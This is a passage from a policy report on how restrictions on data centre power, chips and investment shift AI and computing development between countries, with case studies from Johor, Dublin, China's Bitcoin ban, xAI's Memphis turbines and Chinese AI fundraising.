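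The Indonesian island of Batam is also next to Singapore, but in July 2025 it had only 8 megawatts of live capacity, while Johor had 487. One operator bought land in both places during the pause and built in Johor first because approvals were quicker there. The pause gave operators a reason to leave Singapore, and they went to Johor because of its power, land and permits.

Dublin's record is harder to interpret. Ireland's energy regulator tightened the rules for connecting data centres in November 2021, and the grid operator, EirGrid, then effectively stopped offering new connections around the capital. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Operators who already had connection agreements kept adding equipment to their buildings. A limit on new connections can therefore take years to reduce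 growth, even if no operator moves elsewhere.

No single neighbour absorbed Dublin's data centre demand the way Johor absorbed Singapore's. Data centre capacity grew in many European countries after 2021, and most of that growth would probably have happened without Dublin's restrictions, so any estimate of a leakage rate would be little more than a guess. In December 2025 the Irish regulator allowed new grid connections again, provided that large data centres supply their own generation or storage to match their demand.

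### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

The best measurements of power-hungry computing moving between countries come from Bitcoin mining. Miners run specialised computers that compete to add entries to the currency's ledger, and the winners receive new coins. Anyone can see the network's total computing power. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, estimates each country's share from the internet addresses of miners who belong to cooperating groups.

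China's government announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May 2021, when the country had about 44% of the world's total. The Bitcoin network's computing power fell by 38% in June, rose by about 20% over July and August, and was back at its May level by December.

As mining relocated between April and August 2021, the United States' share rose from 17% to 35%, Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18% and Russia's from 7% to 11%, according to Cambridge's data. These shares overstate the growth in each country because the whole network shrank by about a quarter. Mining in the United States grew by around half, although its share roughly doubled.

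China's measured share was zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September and was still 21% in January 2022. Miners can't build that much capacity in a month. Cambridge's researchers concluded that many had probably never stopped and had hidden their locations until they felt safer. Roughly half of China's earlier share therefore survived or returned despite the ban. A regulator who relied on the erroneous zero would have thought the ban had worked completely.

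In Kazakhstan, the new miners worsened a power shortage, and the government cut off their electricity in January 2022. By then the country's share of mining had fallen to 13%. Kazakhstan turned against miners in less than a year, whereas Johor took about three years to go from welcoming data centres to vetting them.

Bitcoin's design makes leakage unusually high because the network pays out the same number of coins however many machines compete for them. When 38% of the computing power disappeared, each remaining machine earned about 60% more coins, which gave miners everywhere a strong reason to expand. By contrast, an AI developer in Texas doesn't automatically earn more when one in Singapore loses its power supply.

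AI campuses also can't move as fast as miners did. A mining machine works alone, needs only a slow internet connection and can run in a shed or a shipping container. If the power fails for an hour, the miner loses an hour's income. Chips in a training run need fast links to thousands of others, and the newest need liquid cooling, so a developer can't move them until a suitable building is ready. Taking three months to move a working gigawatt of AI servers would also waste about $2 billion. AI developers therefore tend to leave existing chips where they are and put new ones elsewhere, as the carbon leakage studies found for factories.

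### Gas turbines in Memphis

Generating power on site lets a developer keep its location and avoid the queue for a grid connection. The best-known example is xAI, the developer of Grok and now part of SpaceX. In 2024 it opened a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, before the grid could supply enough power, and ran much of it on gas turbines mounted on trailers. It had the first 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working in about four months. At 2 kilowatts each, these chips need around 200 megawatts, and a US grid request of that size takes more than four and a half years.

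The legal dispute is over whether xAI needed air pollution permits before it switched the turbines on. The company and local officials treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without a permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, argued that the federal Clean Air Act has no such exemption for turbines of this size, and in June 2025 it gave notice that it would sue. Its lawyers had counted as many as 35 turbines at the site, and in July the county issued a permit for 15.

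xAI put the turbines for its second data centre, Colossus 2, in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. The data centre itself is in Tennessee, so the company needed air permits for the turbines from a different state. Mississippi's regulators also let turbines on trailers run without a permit at first. They approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, and in April the NAACP sued over the ones that had been running without permits.

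By November 2026 Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The turbines had already given xAI the early start it most needed, whatever the courts decide about the permits. People living nearby bear much of the harm because they breathe the exhaust.

On-site power is harder to use on a larger scale. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than one gigawatt of off-grid generation. One reason is that a site that size needs a major gas pipeline. Developers also usually treat their own turbines as a stopgap. Colossus, for example, now uses the grid when demand is low and its own generation at peak times.

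A developer can also get a connection sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is strained. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the existing US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their use by the equivalent of 22 hours a year. A developer would lose about 0.25% of its computation, a much smaller loss than the extra cost of paying triple for power. However, it is difficult to get utilities to offer such terms.

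### Local pauses in the United States

Some American towns and counties have stopped approving data centres. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year pause in August 2025 after residents opposed a large project. Maine's legislature voted in April 2026 to pause approvals of data centres above 20 megawatts statewide until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill.

A single local pause does little to limit AI development, because the United States has more than 3,000 counties and a developer can apply to another one. If the next county has power to spare, probably close to 100% of the blocked development will move elsewhere. But good sites with a strong grid connection are rare, so a pause at one of them hinders a developer more than a pause where there is little spare power.

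Local opposition affects data centre construction mainly by delaying projects. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $98 billion of US projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. The property consultancy JLL estimated that 57% of data centre projects worldwide had delays of at least three months in 2025, according to Jim and Azhar. JLL attributes the delays to grid connections and equipment shortages as well as residents, so the figure overstates the effect of local opposition alone.

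### Splitting one run across 23 sites

A developer who can't find one huge power supply can train a single model across several data centres, each with a medium-sized supply. Epoch AI worked out what this would take for a 10-gigawatt training run, about 100 times larger than the largest run at the time. Its plan would connect 23 sites in the eastern United States with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, each site next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity.

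Training repeats the same steps about 1.8 million times:

- Each site processes its share of a large batch of text, which takes about 4.8 seconds.
- Each site calculates how the model's parameters should change to fit its share of the text.
- The sites exchange these results and combine them.
- Every site updates its own copy of the model, and the next batch begins.

The exchange is the step that distance slows down. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters and a connection that carries 6 quadrillion bits a second. At 16 bits per parameter, sending the results takes:

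*72 × 10¹² × 16 ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.19 seconds*

Light takes another 0.024 seconds to travel through the fibre, which brings the total to about 0.22 seconds, under 5% of the time spent on each batch. Even if the chips sat idle for all of that time, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fibre and the rest for switches. That is under 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the servers would cost another $150 billion. The lost time is more expensive than the fibre, since five days of a 10-gigawatt cluster cost almost $1.2 billion at the annual rate given earlier.

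These figures come from a model, and nobody has built such a network. Epoch AI doubts that all 23 power plants would offer their spare capacity. The developer would need permits in many states for both the fibre and the buildings, and each extra link could fail during the run. A future training method might also require more communication than the network could carry. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to split runs only when they have no better option.

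Developers have already spread training across multiple locations on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes Microsoft and Google building connected data centres of about a gigawatt each, ten of which could share a 10-gigawatt training run.

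Splitting a run gets round a limit on how much power one place can supply, but not a limit on total power use.

### Power in the Gulf, chips from the United States

The Gulf states offer AI developers plenty of energy and land, and their governments can approve a site quickly. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and other American companies. It planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

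The planned 5-gigawatt campus in the Emirates needs US export approval for its chips as well as electricity. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to the Emirates or Saudi Arabia. Only in November 2025, six months after the campus was announced, did the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It approved the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. At about 3 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips use roughly 100 megawatts, or 2% of the campus's planned power. Using all 5 gigawatts would take around 1.7 million chips. American cloud companies can apply for their own licences to supply the rest, but the US government still decides how much of the campus's power developers can use for advanced chips.

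Data centre operators in Johor had found the power that Singapore lacked, but they learned in November 2026 that they also needed tenants who could get chips. Many had filled their buildings with Chinese tenants. After the United States restricted those tenants' access to chips, a property consultant told Mustaffa that projects relying on them could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project predicted that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia might never open.

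## Replacing restricted investment with state and foreign money

A government can restrict who funds these chips, buildings and turbines, but money is much easier to replace than chips. Money from any lender buys the same servers, and thousands of funds, banks and companies can help provide it, while only a few companies can make advanced AI chips.

State or foreign money may cost more than the investment it replaces. Suppose a developer borrows $44 billion, Epoch AI's figure for the typical capital cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, and the new lender charges five percentage points more interest than the old one. The extra interest is $2.2 billion in the first year and averages about half that if the developer repays the loan steadily. That average adds roughly 13% to the data centre's yearly cost of $8.5 billion. The interest rate would have to rise by about 30 percentage points to increase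 costs by about 80%, which is how much more it costs to train on A100s than on H100s.

A limit on investment could still slow a developer if nobody else wanted to invest, or if the investors it excluded had provided something besides money. The US outbound investment rule is the best available test of both possibilities.

### What the US rule covers

President Biden ordered the restrictions in August 2023, almost 17 months before they took effect on 2 January 2025. According to the US Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)*, Americans may not take a stake in a Chinese company that develops an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. They also may not fund companies that design or make advanced chips, or that develop AI for certain sensitive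 uses, whatever the model's size. Americans can invest in a company whose largest model took between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, but they must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.

The rule applies to Americans who work abroad. An American partner at a Singaporean fund can't direct the fund to make a prohibited investment, but can recuse themselves and let colleagues make it. The maximum civil penalty is generally twice the value of the deal, and the Treasury can force the investor to sell.

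A limit of 10²⁵ operations does not cover some important models. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the limit, so a developer whose largest model was V3 could have taken American money as long as the investor reported it. Training methods also improve every year, which lets developers train more capable models without exceeding this or any other fixed limit on operations.

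The US rule restricting investment in Chinese AI has several exceptions. Americans can buy publicly traded shares. They can put up to $2 million into a foreign fund that invests in Chinese AI, or any amount if the fund promises not to use their money for restricted deals. The rule covers loans only if they give the lender certain rights, so it doesn't restrict most ordinary bank lending.

In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered and gives the Treasury until 13 March 2027 to write new regulations. According to the law firm Steptoe, the 2025 rule stays in force until then.

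The Treasury's proposal, published on 22 October 2026, would prohibit investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the Treasury dropped the computation limits because the technology is advancing too fast to identify the advanced models by any single number. Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the proposal would apply to investments above $50,000 and would still exclude stock purchases.

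Few investors have reported deals so far. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) counts about 100 notifications in the rule's first 21 months, for AI and chips together. The rule may have deterred Americans from investing in Chinese AI, or they may have used the exceptions. Some may also have ignored the reporting requirement, since the Treasury says it is watching for deals that should have been reported.

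### Who paid instead

Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, raised foreign money before the rule took effect. In May 2024 Prosperity7, a venture capital fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a $400 million funding round that valued Zhipu at about $3 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Saudi Fund Joins $400 Million Financing for China AI Firm Zhipu* (2024) called Prosperity7 the first known foreign backer of a major Chinese developer of generative AI. Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, describes it as a minority investor, and even if it had supplied the whole $400 million, it would have owned only about 13% of Zhipu.

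That December, Zhipu raised another 3 billion yuan from investors including state-backed institutions, according to *China's Zhipu AI Raises USD412 Million in Latest Fundraiser* (Zhang, 2024). The rule took effect two weeks later. The table covers Zhipu and two other developers, DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax, from then until late 2026.

| Date | Developer | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
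| May 2024 | Zhipu | $0.4 billion | Prosperity7 and others |
| December 2024 | Zhipu | $0.4 billion | State-backed institutions, venture capital firms |
| January 2026 | Zhipu | $0.6 billion | Stock market listing |
| January 2026 | MiniMax | $0.6 billion | Stock market listing |
| Around May 2026 | DeepSeek | about $7.4 billion | Tencent, the battery maker CATL |
| July 2026 | Zhipu | $4.0 billion | Buyers of new shares |
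| July 2026 | MiniMax | $2.0 billion | Buyers of new shares and bonds |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | $5.0 billion | Buyers of new shares and bonds |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek | $15.8 billion | Tencent, CATL, state companies |

Zhipu already had access to Saudi and Chinese state money before the rule took effect. These developers gained access to the stock market a year after the rule took effect, and very large sums followed at about 18 months. In 2026 the three companies raised around $35 billion.

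### DeepSeek's investors

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had refused outside money for years, so the company lost no funding when the American investment rule took effect. He later accepted outside money, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes who invested. According to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which retells the article in Chinese, nearly 30 investors put 105.5 billion yuan into the second round, in October. Tencent invested 10 billion yuan, as it had in the first round, and CATL and its chairman raised their contribution from 5 billion to 10 billion. State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, supplied 27% of the second round, up from 2% of the first.

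State investors supplied 19% of the two rounds combined, which implies that the first round raised about 50 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion. The state's 2% of that round would then be about 1 billion yuan, the amount China's national AI fund invested. This contradicts Lazarus (2026), who wrote in May in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that DeepSeek's first outside money came from the Chinese government, and named the state's main chip investment fund as the lead investor. According to the later figures, Tencent and CATL were far more important than the state in that round.

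Company registration records support the account of the second round. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that Tencent and CATL each supplied about 9.6% of the money, and China Mobile and a Citic Securities company each supplied about 7.7%. The new investors together got 17.3% of DeepSeek, at a valuation of about $92 billion.

DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the round, partly because the price of advanced Nvidia chips kept rising. In early December, a server with eight B300s cost $3 million in China. At that price, $15.8 billion would buy about 42,000 of the chips, compared with 230,000 at the US price. The restriction on chips therefore reduced DeepSeek's purchasing power far more than the restriction on American investors reduced its funding.

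### The Hong Kong listings

Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax followed a day later. Much of the money came from cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before a listing. Zhipu had eleven, which bought almost HK$3 billion of the HK$4.3 billion in shares on offer, according to Yicai's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) lists Beijing's municipal state capital and large insurance funds among the eleven.

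MiniMax attracted more foreign money. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO* names the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and the South Korean firm Mirae Asset as large investors. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the British asset manager Baillie Gifford also bought shares, according to TMTPost's *Baillie Gifford, Singapore’s GIC Join MiniMax’s $619 Million Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

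The listings were small compared with the share sales that followed. In July, Zhipu sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares, which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes as the first follow-on share sale by a company that only develops language models. In September, it raised another HK$39.3 billion (Caixin, *智谱融资393亿港元 7月以来第二次募资*, 2026). About $3 billion of that came from convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares.

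Zhipu raised this money on such good terms that a shortage of American venture capital has hardly hurt it. TMTPost's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026) reports that the bonds pay no interest and that the new shares sold for HK$714 each. That is more than six times the listing price. The new shares made up 4.5% of the company, so buyers valued Zhipu at about $45 billion, or more than 400 times its 2025 revenue by CAISI's estimate.

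MiniMax had a harder time raising HK$16 billion in July for computing infrastructure and new models, while its share price was falling and early investors were getting their first chance to sell (Hsiao (2026), in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*). Figures from Davis Polk's *MiniMax concurrent HK$16.04 billion placement of shares and convertible bonds* imply a price of HK$268 per new share, a fifth below the close on MiniMax's first day of trading but well above the listing price of HK$165.

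American investors can also return through the stock market, because the rule exempts publicly traded shares. An American fund that buys Zhipu shares from another shareholder doesn't send Zhipu any cash, but it helps support the share price, and a higher price lets Zhipu raise more money from each new share. The October proposal would keep this exemption.

### How much the rule changed

Foreign and domestic investors had already pulled back from Chinese AI before the rule took effect. The value of Chinese AI deals fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to about $10 billion to $11 billion in 2024, and stayed in that range in 2025, according to PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investment.

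The rule may have had an effect despite this timing. Investors knew about Biden's order from August 2023, and a fund that expected a ban had good reason to stop looking at Chinese startups well before 2025. Domestic money may also have replaced American investment, which would keep the total steady even if the rule had removed a lot of American money. Lazarus reports that government-linked investors went from fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025. Most of that growth reflects a decade of Chinese policy, but it left state investors ready to replace Americans.

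A better test would compare companies that the rule treats differently. For example, if American investment fell more sharply for Chinese developers whose models were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations than for those that used slightly fewer, the rule would be a likely cause. Comparing Chinese AI startups with Chinese startups in unrestricted industries would also help separate the rule's effect from that of general worries about China's economy and politics.

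Beijing has made any such comparison harder from 2026 onwards. In late April, China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American money without government approval, according to Lazarus. If an American fund now stays out of Moonshot, either government's restrictions could be the reason.

The rule cost Chinese AI companies at most about $13 billion a year, a figure that rests on the extreme assumption that it caused the entire fall since 2021. DeepSeek alone raised more than that in October 2026, so a well-known developer can now raise as much in China in a few months as the whole industry plausibly lost in a year. This doesn't mean the leakage rate was above 100%, because most of DeepSeek's investors would probably have wanted a stake with or without an American rule.

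Lesser-known companies may have more trouble. The median Chinese AI deal grew from $4 million in 2020 to $7.4 million in 2026, while total investment stayed well below its peak, so there are probably fewer deals. A PitchBook analyst also told Lazarus that the government prefers sectors it can readily influence with capital, such as chips, computing infrastructure and hardware. A small software startup that an American venture fund might once have backed doesn't fit that description well.

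### What other investors can't easily supply

The Treasury justifies the rule by pointing to the "intangible benefits" that come with American investment: prestige, management advice, contacts with skilled workers and other investors, access to markets, and easier fundraising later. It never expected the rule to deprive China of money itself.

For the leading developers, easier fundraising is the weakest part of this argument, given the sums they raised in 2026. Advice and contacts are harder to judge. A venture capitalist who has helped build several American software companies knows things that a battery manufacturer doesn't, and can introduce a startup to American customers. But Tencent has deep experience in software and a huge customer base. Chinese developers that want to sell abroad probably lose the most, since Chinese state shareholders might make foreign customers more suspicious.

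Some founders have tried to keep American investors by moving their companies abroad. Manus, a Chinese AI startup, moved its legal home to Singapore. When the American venture firm Benchmark invested, the Treasury struggled to justify a review, according to Rhodium Group. Meta agreed in 2025 to buy Manus for $2 billion, which reportedly alarmed Beijing and led to its instruction about American capital. The Treasury's proposal would make such moves less useful, because it would count a company as Chinese if its main business activities were in China or a Chinese person could direct its management. Moving a company is also much slower and more disruptive than finding another shareholder, and Beijing now has a strong reason to prevent it.

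New investors may want something in return. DeepSeek's second round included the memory maker CXMT and the chip manufacturer SMIC. Both would gain if DeepSeek trained its models on Chinese chips, though they may not have made that a condition of investing. State investors could also care more about national self-sufficiency than about getting the best model soonest. If a developer moved to Huawei's Ascend chips early to please its shareholders, it would lose training time, as DeepSeek did when its attempt to use Huawei chips delayed a model.

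Gulf investors want computing power at home, and G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi, for OpenAI and others, that provides it. Because that computing power depends on American chips, Washington could in principle ask Gulf funds not to invest in Chinese developers. It doesn't seem to have insisted. Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund appeared among the investors in MiniMax, a Chinese developer, in January 2026, two months after the Commerce Department approved chips for G42.

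### Bank loans in Southeast Asia

Chinese developers don't need to raise all the money for the chips they rent, because the data centre's owner usually pays for the building and sometimes the servers. In Southeast Asia, those owners rely mainly on banks. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans shared by several banks) for the region's data centres since 2023. The amounts below are calculated from her percentages of that total.

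| Lenders | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian banks | 31% | $14.9 billion |
| European banks | 19% | $9.1 billion |
| Chinese banks | 12% | $5.8 billion |
| Others and unidentified | 38% | $18.2 billion |

Chinese banks are bigger lenders than they appear here, because they also lend to the tenants. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion towards a syndicated loan to ByteDance, reportedly to finance data centres in Southeast Asia. That was 64% of the loan, which makes the total about $29.5 billion, more than half the combined value of the region's data centre loans in the table. At Epoch AI's US costs, the full loan would pay for two-thirds of a gigawatt of data centre capacity, or roughly 320,000 Blackwell chips.

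If the other lenders had refused, ByteDance would have needed another $10.6 billion. Chinese banks could probably have supplied much of it, and Garcia Herrero notes that they are more likely to have cheaper funding in yuan. The loan shows that a rule on American shareholders has little effect on a company of ByteDance's size, which can borrow several times what most startups will ever raise.

Loans to data centre owners are even further outside the scope of the outbound investment rule. Garcia Herrero could identify only $3.6 billion of lending to projects that get more than 80% of their revenue from Chinese customers, and she warns that the figure is small because data are scarce. A bank may not know what share of a building Chinese tenants will eventually use. The US private equity firms that own some of the region's largest operators face the same uncertainty. The rule restricts their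 investments in Chinese AI companies, a category that doesn't include a Malaysian landlord renting to ByteDance.

Banks suspended loans in the region in November 2026 because of the new rule on chips. Lenders want to know that a building will have tenants, and tenants who can't get chips have no use for it. A chip rule can therefore restrict finance more effectively than a finance rule.

### Foreign money in American developers

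American developers can also take foreign government money, but they depend on it less. In May 2024 xAI raised $6 billion from the venture firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, Saudi royals and others (Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6 billion from Sequoia, Andreessen, and Saudi royals* (2024)). That would have covered the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus, which cost about $4.5 billion at their launch price. But a one-gigawatt data centre now costs $44 billion, so a developer would need about seven such rounds to pay for it.

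The largest American companies can find that much money without a foreign government. Microsoft's $80 billion of AI spending in 2025 would have paid for almost two one-gigawatt data centres. Garcia Herrero writes that the big US cloud companies pay for data centres from their own cash flow, bonds and private loans. In July 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon had sold $25 billion of bonds in a single sale, more than four times xAI's whole 2024 round. Amazon had to offer buyers extra interest, which suggests that even it can't borrow unlimited amounts at the same rate.

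Sovereign funds matter most to developers without a cloud business to fund them. If the US government barred Gulf investment, an independent developer would have to sell more shares to American investors or take more money from a cloud company, perhaps in return for promising to use its chips. The developer would probably still get its data centre, though it would have different shareholders.

The United States screens foreign investors rather than limiting the total they can invest. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign takeovers and some smaller stakes for national security risks. A sovereign fund that wants a small stake with no board seat or access to technical secrets is much easier to approve than one that wants control. An American developer can therefore take a great deal of foreign money if it gives each investor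 little influence.

The Treasury has been trying to make foreign investment easier. In February 2026 it asked for comments on a Known Investor Program, which could speed up reviews for some foreign investors (*Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, summarised by PolicyRisk, 2026). Eight months later it proposed to tighten the rules on American investment in China. The two policies are consistent if the goal is to give American developers an advantage, but they would not slow AI development worldwide.

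### Capping what developers spend

No government has capped how much its own companies may spend on AI training, so any claim about the effects of such a cap is an inference. The outbound investment rule isn't a close precedent, because it restricts where a developer's money comes from and leaves the developer free to spend whatever it can raise. A spending cap would apply to money from any source, so a developer couldn't get around it by replacing one investor with another.

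Developers would instead try to get more from each dollar. The earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s cost about $103 million for chips, site and electricity. Suppose a government capped spending at that amount. If chips provide 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year and training methods improve threefold, the same budget would buy about four times as much effective computation a year later. To stop developers from training more capable models, the government would have to cut the cap by about three-quarters every year. If methods improved sixfold a year, the annual cut would have to be almost 90%.

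A government would also have to decide which spending counts. A cap on the final training run would not cover failed experiments or generating training data, so a developer could move costs into those categories. A cap on a company's whole AI budget would be harder to evade, but it would also restrict spending on serving customers. Companies that own their chips could report a lower cost for the same run than companies that rent them, so regulators would need standard prices for computing time.

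A cap in one country would leave developers free to train elsewhere, unless it also covered foreign subsidiaries and rented computing power. The evidence from Johor and carbon pricing suggests that companies would move new projects before existing ones. Foreign governments that wanted a local AI industry might help pay for the move.
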